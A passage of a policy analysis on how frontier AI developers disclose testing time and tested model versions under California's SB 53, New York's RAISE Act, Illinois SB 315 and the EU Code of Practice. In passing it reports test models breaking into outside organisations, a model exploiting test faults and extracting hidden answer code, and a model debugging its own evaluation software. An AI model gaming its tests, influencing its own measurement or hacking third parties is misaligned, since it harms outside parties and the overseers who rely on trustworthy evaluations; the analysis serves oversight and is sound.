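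### Proposals to strengthen SB 53

A month before the accusation, OpenAI had itself asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, describes OpenAI as the first major lab to call for changes to the act.

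The request came after models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face in July. The break-in did not trigger the law's disclosure rules. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident covers death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A break-in at another company is hard to fit into that definition if nobody is injured. OpenAI proposed a narrow addition for conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose that party's confidential information.

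Such an amendment would extend the law to the weeks in which testing takes place, but developers would report only accidents during testing, not how long the testing lasted. It might still help indirectly, because a developer that has to monitor every model under evaluation needs to know which models those are and when they are being evaluated. A testing record would consist mostly of those facts.

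In November, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues wrote about how to implement the existing act. They argue that its purpose is to produce evidence, because a government may entrench bad policy if it acts too early and leave people exposed to serious harm if it waits. The choices they list for California include which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how to sort incident information. They also expect that many governments will want to be confident that a model has had appropriate safety testing before release.

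Of these choices, the level of detail required in frameworks most directly affects whether developers disclose testing times. If California expects only general descriptions, developers can leave out timing, but if it expects enough detail for someone to verify compliance, they would find it hard to describe their testing without saying when in development it takes place. The report may well influence the outcome, since one of its writers, Michael Chen, has joined the Office of Emergency Services. Others have joined companies that the act regulates, including Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who is now at Anthropic.

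### New York's discarded record-keeping duty

New York came closer than California to requiring a testing record, but then dropped the requirement. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, would have required large developers to record the specific tests they used to assess a frontier model and the results. Developers would have had to include enough detail for a third party to replicate the testing procedure, and keep the record for as long as the model was deployed plus five years.

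This record-keeping duty would have covered some of the information sought in the disclosure proposal. To repeat a test, an outsider needs to know the prompts, the tools the model could use, the number of attempts and, in most cases, which checkpoint was tested. The date matters less, as does the duration unless the method included a time limit. Developers would not have had to publish the record, so it would mainly have helped investigators after something had gone wrong.

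The first version was stricter than California's law in two other ways. It counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, unless the use was for training, development or evaluation, so the duty to keep test records could begin before public release. It also prohibited knowingly misleading omissions in the required documents, as well as misleading statements. An attorney general could have tried to use that wording against a developer that described its tests at length but concealed that they had lasted two days.

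According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the governor signed this version on 19 December 2025, after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The original act was to take effect 90 days after it became law, on 19 March, so the record-keeping duty may technically have been in force for about a week. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the original article, replaced it with a text modelled on SB 53 and moved the starting date to 1 January 2027.

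New York's new text repeats California's seven items and four summaries nearly word for word. It no longer includes the duty to record tests or the word "omissions". A developer's framework must now describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, while California requires only a description of its approach. The words "in detail" could affect the disclosure of testing times if New York's regulator interprets them strictly.

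### Illinois's audits and machine-readable summaries

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, despite strong opposition from the Trump administration to state laws of this kind (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The act has the same eleven report items as California's law. It adds a yearly independent audit of large developers' compliance and requires the four summaries in a machine-readable format so that others can verify claims about models more easily.

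Software could compare machine-readable testing dates across dozens of models in seconds, but the format requirement does not make developers publish any additional dates. The Illinois act also excludes slightly more from the meaning of "deploy" than California's does, since its exception covers access given primarily for research. A company that labelled a public model "experimental" would therefore have a somewhat better argument in Illinois for delaying its report.

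The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its section on transparency reports sets no later date, but Illinois does not require large developers to have a framework until 2028. During 2027 they would therefore have to summarise assessments made under a framework that the state does not yet require, although those covered by SB 53 already have one.

| Law | In force | What a developer must keep | Maximum penalty |
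|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Start of 2026 | Text it redacts, for five years | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as first signed | Replaced in March 2026 | Tests and results in replicable detail, until five years after deployment ends | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 1 January 2027 | Text it redacts, for five years | $1 million, then $3 million |
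| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Text it redacts, for five years; audit reports, until five years after deployment ends | $1 million, then $3 million |

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three laws for the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. That pace of change is a good reason not to write particular tests into a statute, since they may be obsolete within a year. It is a weaker reason not to require developers to publish dates, because they could still change their methods as often as they like.

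New York could require developers to publish testing dates without passing another law. Section 1429 of the amended RAISE Act lets the new office in the state's Department of Financial Services consider additional publication requirements if it determines that they would promote safety and transparency. The section's examples concern incidents, plans and frameworks, but the list is open-ended. California's agencies have no comparable power under SB 53, so adding testing dates to the report that California requires would take an act of the legislature. The Office of Emergency Services can make regulations that accept federal standards for incident reporting, and the Department of Technology can recommend new definitions. A New York rule would have effects well outside the state, because developers publish their reports online and would have little reason to prepare a separate version without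 the dates.

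## What the EU Code of Practice requires, and who gets to read it

The European Union's rules deal with testing time more directly than SB 53 and the laws modelled on it. The EU Code of Practice requires developers to give their evaluators enough time, and suggests that at least 20 business days (about four weeks) is normally enough. Developers must also describe the resources their evaluators had in a Model Report, which goes to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for these models. The public gets at most a summary.

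### A voluntary code under a binding law

The binding rules are in the EU's AI Act. Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. The Code explains how to do this. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, it is a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts and published on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is adequate for showing compliance. A developer that doesn't sign the Code must still obey the Act and prove in some other way that it does.

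The rules on testing are in the Code's Safety and Security chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Under the chapter, following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the AI Act, so the AI Office could accept that a signatory followed the Code and still find that it broke the law.

The obligations began on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test a model itself, require a developer to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted or withdrawn. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk puts the maximum fine at 3% of global annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, that would be $600 million, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models released before 2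 August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### Twenty business days

Signatories run quick, often automated evaluations throughout a model's development, at points they choose. These evaluations don't have to meet the Code's standards for rigour or time. But before putting the model on the market, a signatory must complete a full risk assessment, whose evaluations must meet the standards in Appendix 3 of the chapter.

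Appendix 3.4 requires that evaluation teams receive adequate access to the model, including a version with few safeguards where appropriate, and information such as past results. They must also have computing power, staff, engineering support, and enough time to design or adapt their evaluations, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The time needed depends on the risk and the method, particularly how new the method is. As an example, Samwald and colleagues write that "at least 20 business days" is appropriate for most risks and methods.

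This is weaker than a minimum testing period. A signatory could allow only ten days, but because the 20-day figure sets a general expectation, it would have to argue that ten were enough, for example because it had reused a well-established automated test. The 20 days include preparation and analysis, so the tests themselves may run for far less time. The chapter also doesn't specify whether a team that tests for three risks needs 20 days in total or 20 for each.

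Appendix 3.5 also requires signatories to bring in qualified independent evaluators and to give them adequate time by the same standard. Signatories are exempt if the model is "similarly safe" to an earlier model, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. This second 20-day figure is unrelated to the length of testing. A signatory without outside evaluators must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

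Outside evaluation is part of the full assessment, so it must happen before the model goes on the market. Google gave the UK AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after release. Under the Code, Google would have needed other qualified evaluators to test the model before release, unless an exception applied. The Code does not give any particular institute a right of access, so Anthropic could withhold Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute and still comply if other qualified evaluators tested it.

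Twenty business days is at the upper end of what outside evaluators have been getting. Charnock and colleagues found that some had less than a week. METR's work on GPT-5 came close to 20 days. From the day METR received its first checkpoint to the day before release, 20 business days passed, but METR shared its preliminary results on the 17th of those days.

*Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, objected to an earlier draft of the Code. It argued that giving outside evaluators "sufficient time", engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access went far beyond existing norms, under which developers admit selected assessors on strict conditions. The drafters kept time, engineering support and computing budgets in the final text, but changed "non-restrictive" access to "adequate" access.

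### Whether signatories must report the time

Measure 7.3(1)(g) is the relevant provision for reporting how much time evaluators had, which the AI Office cannot learn from the duty to allow enough time alone. It requires the Model Report to include "a description of the access and other resources" that the signatory gave its internal evaluation teams and its independent evaluators.

The measure refers to Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 for the resources in question, though it does not mention time itself. Appendix 3.4 lists time, and Appendix 3.5 treats it as a resource in the phrase "time, and other resources". The recitals also say to interpret the chapter in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. The AI Office can hardly judge whether a team had adequate time without knowing how much time the team had.

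A signatory's lawyer could still argue for leaving the figure out. Measure 8.2, on the resources that management must allocate to risk work, lists people, money, information and computing power, but not time. Elsewhere, the Code requires reports of serious incidents to include the incident's start and end dates, and a Model Report's change log to show when each change was made. The lawyer could say that if the drafters had wanted testing dates, they would have asked for them too. A signatory might also write only that its teams had "adequate time" and call this a description.

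The case for a duty to report time is stronger, because Measure 7.3 points directly to the appendices on evaluation teams, whereas Measure 8.2 concerns management in general. But this duty would cover only the duration of testing, not its dates. A signatory could satisfy it by writing that its biological-risk team had 25 business days. The AI Office could not tell from that whether the work ended a week or three months before release, or which checkpoint the team tested.

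Other parts of the Model Report may fill some of these gaps. Signatories must explain how they conducted their evaluations and compare scores across versions of the model. They must also supply any available reports from independent evaluators, who sometimes give their access dates. Signatories can arrange for the evaluators to describe their access and resources directly to the AI Office, which would let an evaluator report that it had nine days, for example, without the developer editing the account.

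### From the AI Office to the public

How much a reader can learn about testing time depends on which document the reader is entitled to see.

| Document | Reader | When | Required content on testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Model Report | AI Office | Without delay, if the full report will be late | None |
| Full Model Report | AI Office | By market placement, or up to 15 business days later | Access and other resources of evaluation teams |
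| Detailed evaluation records | AI Office | On request, for at least 10 years after market placement | Not specified |
| Summary of the Model Report | The public | No deadline stated | None |

Signatories must send the AI Office the full report without redactions, except those that national security laws require. A signatory can use the 15-day extension only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report explains why the signatory judged the risks acceptable and describes any major changes in the risk landscape, but it can leave out the evaluation results and the evaluators' resources. The AI Office may therefore not learn how long testing lasted until three weeks after the public began using the model.

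Google's much-criticised delay in publishing its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was only one day longer than the Code allows for a confidential report. Fifteen business days from the model's release would have ended on 15 April 2025, and Google published the card on 16 April. The extension applies only to the report, and a signatory must still finish its full assessment before release.

The AI Act's confidentiality rules apply once the AI Office has the report. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the assessment's results and the safeguards, but the measure does not mention the evaluators' resources.

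The chapter doesn't specify who decides what is necessary, so in practice the signatory decides first. An outside researcher could argue that testing time is necessary because nobody can judge a reassuring result without knowing how thoroughly the evaluators tested the model. The signatory could answer that the AI Office already has this information and can act on it. The measure lists the minimum contents of a summary, and testing time is not among them, so a signatory takes little risk by leaving it out.

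### The exemption for "similarly safe" models

A signatory does not have to publish a summary for a new model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" by comparing well with a safe reference model. The reference can be a model that was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, or a later one that has passed a full assessment and whose Model Report the AI Office has received. The signatory must also know the reference model well and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable.

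The signatory must make a three-part comparison for each risk. First, it must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm. Second, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. Third, the signatory must not know of any difference in design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

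A model that qualifies as similarly safe doesn't need independent evaluators or a public summary, but it still needs a Model Report in which the signatory justifies the comparison. Measure 10.2 does not state whether a model needs a summary if it is similarly safe for, say, biological weapons but not for cyberattacks. The rule on six-monthly updates to Model Reports requires the model to be similarly safe "for each identified systemic risk". The same condition would make sense for summaries, but the text doesn't include it.

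Suppose OpenAI released GPT-4.1 today and it counted as a model with systemic risk. OpenAI could propose GPT-4o as the reference, since it was on the market well before July 2025. But GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4o by 21 percentage points on software problems. Programming skill is relevant to cyberattacks, so OpenAI would have to show that such a large gain did not materially raise the risk.

A comparison with o1 would work better for some risks. GPT-4.1 scored lower than o1 on hard science questions, which might support an exemption for biological risk, but it scored higher on software. OpenAI's best choice would be o3, which beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks and was also on the market before July 2025. The real GPT-4.1 does not have to comply until August 2027, and OpenAI could make this comparison if it still offers the model then.

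In 2025, OpenAI told a journalist that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Under the Code, it would have to defend a similar claim to a regulator with benchmark scores. If the claim succeeded for every risk, the public would still get no summary and would not learn how long testing lasted, much as in 2025.

Under the exemption, the results of quick tests can also determine whether a developer runs longer ones. A developer relying on the multiple-choice virology test that Reed and colleagues examined could have concluded that o3 was no more dangerous than o1, although o3 did better on the harder version. The Code limits this problem by requiring a safety margin for measurement errors and by considering known differences between the models as well as their scores, but a developer that has tested only briefly will know of fewer differences.

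### The first requests for information

The AI Office made its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, within a month of gaining its new powers, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026). Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, writes that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

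Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said two days later in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) that the subjects included how much access developers give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. She did not mention testing time, though an answer about access could easily include the number of days an evaluator had.

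News reports differ on how many companies received these questions. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports more than 30 requests, mostly about safety and copyright. Euractiv gives the same figure for the copyright questions alone and reports that the Commission asked only some developers of the most advanced models about safety. Virkkunen explained that the Commission had already been in close contact with others. Therefore, probably far fewer than 30 companies had to answer questions about evaluation.

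In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as targets of an investigation into AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews article, says the AI Office found that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient. Virkkunen again listed security, "external evaluation" and monitoring as subjects of the requests, so these may be the August requests rather than new ones.

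Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing. This dispute need not affect Model Reports, because a signatory must provide one when it puts the model on the market, whatever happened during testing.

A request for information carries more weight than an invitation to volunteer documents because developers can face fines for not responding or for giving incomplete or misleading answers, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. So far the Commission has preferred what it calls "technical compliance dialogues", private discussions in which developers explain their practices and the AI Office suggests improvements. These discussions could lead to longer testing without the public knowing.

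The AI Office has limited staff for this work. Before the new powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that 40 of the office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. The office can also get information from whistleblowers. On the day enforcement began, the Commission already had a secure reporting tool for people who work with AI developers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A tester who got only days with a model could use the tool to report a possible violation, whereas OpenAI's testers went to the Financial Times in 2025.

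The AI Office has also begun to clarify parts of Appendix 3.5. In July 2026 it presented experts from 19 organisations with a system for scoring outside evaluators. The criteria in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* (2026) cover evaluators' expertise and their independence from the developer. Similar guidance on "adequate time" could settle whether the 20 days apply to each risk and whether Model Reports must include dates.

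### Who has signed, and what they have published

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. In practice, that chapter applies only to signatories whose models carry systemic risk, which excludes many of the smaller companies on the list. Meta and the major Chinese developers have not signed. They must still comply with Article 55 if they offer models with systemic risk in the EU, but they have not committed to the 20-day figure or to the Code's form of Model Report.

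Measure 10.2 does not prescribe a title or format for public summaries, so a signatory can use its ordinary safety report. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has sections on the model's capabilities and safeguards, which correspond to the two things a summary must describe. OpenAI groups the capability results under its own categories: biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The Code has a different list of four risks, which includes loss of control and harmful manipulation and also appears in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. A reader using the card as a summary under the Code would have to match the two lists.

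Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI publishes its Safety and Security Model Reports, which would be more than the Code requires. According to OpenAI's help page *EU AI Act*, European customers can also request model documentation through a form. The form is meant for businesses that use the models, and the AI Act entitles them to documents other than the Model Report.

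The Code requires signatories to define risk tiers for the four named risks and use them to justify each release in the Model Report. Because the Code overlaps with OpenAI's framework, OpenAI may have given the AI Office the risk tiers that the Midas Project complained it could not find in public.

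## Defining when testing starts and ends and how to measure its length

A developer can honestly measure the length of its testing in several ways and get very different answers. For example, the EU Code's figure of 20 business days includes preparing the tests and analysing the results, whereas a system card's figure of "8 days" for outside testers may cover only the days on which they had access to the model. To make such figures comparable, drafters have to specify which work counts, when the measured period starts and ends, and what unit to use.

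### The stages of an evaluation

An evaluation takes time at five stages: design, elicitation, running, debugging and analysis. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, describes the first four stages for automated tests in its *Best Practice* guidance.

During design, evaluators decide what to measure and how to score the answers, choose or write the questions, and write the code. They can do nearly all of this before the final checkpoint exists. The Network recommends preregistration, in which a team approves its experiments and drafts its report before it connects to the model.

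Elicitation means finding the prompts, tools and settings that bring out a model's full ability. Evaluators who skip it may wrongly conclude that a model cannot do something. The Network suggests using two to five questions for exploration and 70–80% of the rest for tuning the prompts, then holding back the other 20–30% for the final score so that the tuning does not inflate it. A team can practise on an earlier checkpoint, but prompts that work well on one version may work badly on the next, so the team has to repeat at least some of this work on the final version.

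Evaluators then run the tests, starting with small batches to catch faults early. They debug as they go, reading transcripts (records of what the model received and did) for misread instructions, unexpected refusals and cheating. They can fix faults in their own software using any model, but they can learn how a new model cheats only by testing that model. In the final stage, analysis, someone has to decide which runs are valid, how uncertain the scores are and whether the model has reached a danger threshold.

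A developer that prepares early can therefore test a final checkpoint quickly without being less thorough. Even so, a new model may require experiments that nobody had planned. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before release. According to miclchen, Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected that the experiments it needed would take significant time to develop.

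### Choosing the first and last day

A developer that wants to report a long testing period can start counting early. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before launch, and could count from then if preparation qualified as testing. Google ran evaluations throughout the training of Gemini 2.5, so it could count from the first checkpoint it tested. A developer that reuses old tests might also include the periods that produced them. For example, OpenAI checked GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks that it had found in "previous testing periods".

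The end date is just as flexible. Outside testers worked on GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024, but OpenAI released the model on 13 May. Only about two and a half of the nearly four months of testing could have influenced the release.

A length given in days is also ambiguous unless the report specifies calendar or working days. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 states that the UK AI Security Institute began testing on 13 November 2025 and that the work "lasted 8 days". Eight calendar days would have ended on 20 November, four days before release, while eight working days would have ended on 24 November, the day of release. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported that METR's work lasted 15 days and METR reported three weeks, which agree only if OpenAI was counting working days.

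Exact dates avoid this problem. OpenAI reported that SecureBio assessed two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. A reader can work out that this period covered eight calendar days or six weekdays, and that it included Easter. The dates still don't show how SecureBio divided its time between the checkpoints.

A workable definition would start the testing window on the first day evaluators ran any part of a stated evaluation, including elicitation, on a stated checkpoint. The window would end with the last run that contributed to the published result. Developers would list testing after release separately, and could describe preparation without counting it in the total. Evaluators who follow the Network's advice already have the necessary records, because they label each run as debugging, development or final testing and note the model version.

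Under this definition, a developer could easily make its testing look longer than it was. It could put a single question to a checkpoint in March, do the substantive testing in May and report a two-month window. Drafters can reduce the benefit of doing this by also requiring a measure of how much testing took place within the window.

### Four ways to measure the length

**Elapsed working days** are the easiest figure to understand and check. They show the maximum time evaluators had to notice something odd, think about it and try again. But evaluators may spend far less time testing than the window allows. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had a one-week window with Claude Opus 4.5, which included "at least 2–3 days of red-teaming", according to miclchen's list.

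**Staff hours** measure human attention more directly. Ten people working for a week put in as many hours as one person working for ten weeks. To use this measure, drafters must decide whether to count engineers who keep the servers running, and developers must get figures from outside testers. The amount of work a person can do in an hour also changes as tools improve. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to make a program for training models run faster. Those assisted by Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Opus 4.6. Evaluators do plenty of similar programming, though the task was not itself a safety evaluation.

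**Computing time** captures automated work that the first two measures miss. In its safety report for GPT-5.6, OpenAI writes that it spent over 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request. It expressed the total as hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, so that readers can compare work done on different hardware. A single A100 would need about 80 years to do this work, but 10,000 of them could do it in under three days. The figure covers attacks on the safeguards, not tests of what the model can do. Computing time also rises when the tests are inefficient or the model needs more computation to run, and it does not show whether anyone examined the results.

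**The number of days between the last result and the release decision** shows whether the findings could have affected that decision. METR finished evaluating o1-preview on 9 September 2024 and OpenAI released it on 12 September, so there were at most three days to act on METR's results. This gap doesn't measure how much testing took place, and a developer can widen it by stopping sooner. It also depends on the date of an internal decision, which may come well before the public release.

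### One model, three truthful answers

Suppose a developer tests an earlier checkpoint on working days 1 to 20 and freezes the final checkpoint on day 21. It runs an automated suite on the final checkpoint on days 22 and 23, and outside testers have access to that checkpoint on days 22 to 26. Managers approve the release on day 27, and the developer releases the model on day 28. The table adds invented figures for staff and computing.

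| Work | Working days | Staff hours | Chip hours | Days from last result to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal tests, earlier checkpoint | 20 (days 1–20) | 640 | 6,000 | 7 |
| Automated suite, final checkpoint | 2 (days 22–23) | 16 | 24,000 | 4 |
| Outside testers, final checkpoint | 5 (days 22–26) | 120 | 1,000 | 1 |

The developer can truthfully report that it tested the model for 26 working days, counting from the first test to the last. It can also report the 5 days that outside testers had the final checkpoint, or the 2 days that its own suite ran on it. Only the 26-day figure exceeds the EU's 20 days, and it includes 20 days on an unreleased checkpoint and one day without testing.

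The earlier checkpoint received about four-fifths of the staff hours, but the final one received about four-fifths of the computing time. A developer allowed to choose its own measure could therefore make either checkpoint look like the main subject of the testing.

The last column matters most for the outside testers. Managers had one working day to consider their findings. If managers had approved the release on day 24 instead, the testing would have been just as long, but the outside testers' final results could not have affected the decision.

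A developer could also stretch the window with little extra work. In the example, asking a single trial question 30 working days before day 1 would raise the total from 26 days to 56 while adding perhaps one staff hour.

### Can a short test be a good one?

A more basic objection to all of these measures of time is that AI agents working in parallel can now do in hours or days what used to take people weeks. OpenAI defended its testing on similar grounds in 2025.

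Evidence for the objection has grown since then. In December 2025, *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presented a tool that turns a description of a behaviour into a full set of tests. One AI agent invents the scenarios, another plays the user and any software the tested model tries to use, and a third scores the resulting transcripts. The team ran three sets of 100 scenarios for each combination of 16 models and four behaviours, including sabotage and resistance to being shut down, for a total of 19,200 simulated interactions. Anthropic notes that such evaluations generally take a long time to develop, but these took only a few days to conceive, refine and generate.

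The fast results still had some value. The team instructed models to behave in ten odd ways, such as flattering the user, and Bloom distinguished nine of these altered models from the originals. In the tenth case, self-promotion, the original model promoted itself about as much as the altered one. Agents are also typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

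Testing time is also a poor basis for comparing evaluators with different access to a model. Charnock and colleagues explain that evaluators who can see the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can estimate its performance directly, whereas others have to ask the same question many times. Evaluators may learn more in a week with that access than in two weeks without it.

Yet Bloom's quick results relied on slower human work. The few days do not include building the tool, during which researchers repeatedly read transcripts and corrected the AI judge. They then scored 40 transcripts by hand to check it. The best judge's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with theirs, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Explaining the self-promotion result also took a manual review. Gupta and colleagues warn that Bloom cannot capture behaviour that depends on interaction with real people, and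 that it suits subjective traits better than tasks with objectively correct answers.

Human studies are the hardest to speed up. An uplift study measures whether people do a task better with a model than without it, for example by giving one group the model and another an internet search. Evaluators can recruit more participants and have them work at the same time, but they cannot shorten each participant's session. METR's study of how much AI speeds up programmers needed eight hours of active work from each participant. If a study of biological risk has novices practise laboratory work for a month, a faster model does not shorten it.

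Expert red-teaming can also take weeks, even with a large team. Microsoft had more than 70 experts attack GPT-5, and they spent several weeks testing multiple checkpoints. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI combined its 700,000 GPU hours of automated attacks with work by human experts and external testers. Both companies had ample computing power but evidently did not think automated attacks were enough, though neither case proves that the experts needed all that time.

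Analysis can take longer as models become more capable, because they find more ways to cheat. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often exploited faults in the tests, and in one case it extracted hidden code containing the expected answer. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours if it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. Repeating the same tests would not have resolved the difference, because the estimates depend on what counts as a valid success.

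Evaluation design has also been hard to automate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. As part of that work, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) attributes similar failures by coding assistants to the specialised reasoning that evaluation design requires. It proposes an automated system that gives the assistants specific guidance for each of six stages, so this difficulty may not last.

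Automation can also make the results less independent. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes a summary of "On evaluation integrity under time pressure", a section of Anthropic's safety report for Claude Opus 4.6. According to the summary, Anthropic was short of time and had the model debug the software used to evaluate it. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such a role to influence the measurement of its own capabilities. The summary gives no evidence that this happened, but a developer that saves time this way gives up some of the assurance that testing is meant to provide.

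The objection is therefore right about automated tests, for which the number of days reveals little, but it is much weaker for work that depends on people. Even for that work, a short period is more informative than a long one, because it shows which studies could not have been done. If all testing took two days, readers know that nobody ran a month-long human study and can ask whether the risk called for one.

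### Which measures belong together

The disclosure should center on the first and last day of each evaluation, with a separate entry for each checkpoint. Readers can calculate the working days from those dates. Each entry should also give staff hours, listed separately for the developer's employees and outside testers, so that one early trial run is not mistaken for weeks of work. The developer should also state the date of the release decision so that readers can see which results came in time to influence it.

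Developers should report computing time only for automated tests, where it replaces staff hours as the main measure of effort. They should convert it to hours on a named chip, as OpenAI did, and state what the computing was for. For expert interviews and human studies, the figures would be small and uninformative.

Each entry also needs a brief description of the method, such as "automated suite" or "expert red-teaming", because two days is enough for some methods and too short for others. The table for the 28-day example would contain nearly everything required if it gave calendar dates instead of day numbers. The rule should not require just a single total, because the developer in that example could then publish only "26 working days".

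## Identifying which version of the model was tested

The dates and hours in a testing record apply to one version of a model, but the public often gets a different version. Depending on how the two differ, a test result may be useless or a cautious estimate for the released version. Readers can tell which only if the developer identifies the tested version and explains how it relates to the released one.

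### Why the tested version differs from the released one

Developers start testing before training ends because some evaluations take weeks and they want early warning of dangerous abilities. Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it generally tests several "snapshots" (checkpoints), then judges the risk from the "production release candidate" and the trend leading up to it. The trend is a good reason to test early, because a dangerous ability that has barely grown over several checkpoints is less likely to jump in the last one, unless the developer changes its training method late.

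Evaluators also test versions that the developer does not plan to release. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may score badly on a test of dangerous knowledge because it declines to answer. Developers therefore make a "helpful-only" version without this training, to see what someone who got past the refusals could obtain.

Versions can also differ outside the model's weights. A released product includes a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation), tools such as web search, and often classifiers (separate programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges). A developer can change all of these in the last days before release without retraining the model. It can also offer the same weights as two products. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has stricter safeguards and is open to everyone, whereas Anthropic gives only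 vetted users direct access to Mythos. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) notes that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench because its cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cyberattacks.

Sometimes the versions differ because the developer fixed a problem that the evaluator found. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received access on 26 October 2026 to variants that shared one checkpoint but had different safeguards. With the classifiers off, an early variant rarely refused requests from SecureBio's benchmark on evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. SecureBio received updated launch candidates on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before release.

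OpenAI would be penalised for fixing the problem if a rule treated any difference between the tested and released versions as a fault. But readers could not have told the variant that rarely refused from the one that always refused if the record had named only the checkpoint they shared.

### Which differences undermine a result

The effect of a difference between the tested and released versions depends on what the evaluation measures. In a test of dangerous ability, evaluators want to know the most a determined user could get out of the model. Removing refusals and classifiers usually raises the score, so testing without them gives a cautious upper estimate for the released version.

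*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier checkpoints are often less capable, so a reassuring score from one may not hold for the final model. Testing a model without tools can also understate its capabilities. The paper cites research in which training a model to use tools, or giving it software that helps it work through a task, raised its scores enough to rival those of significantly larger models.

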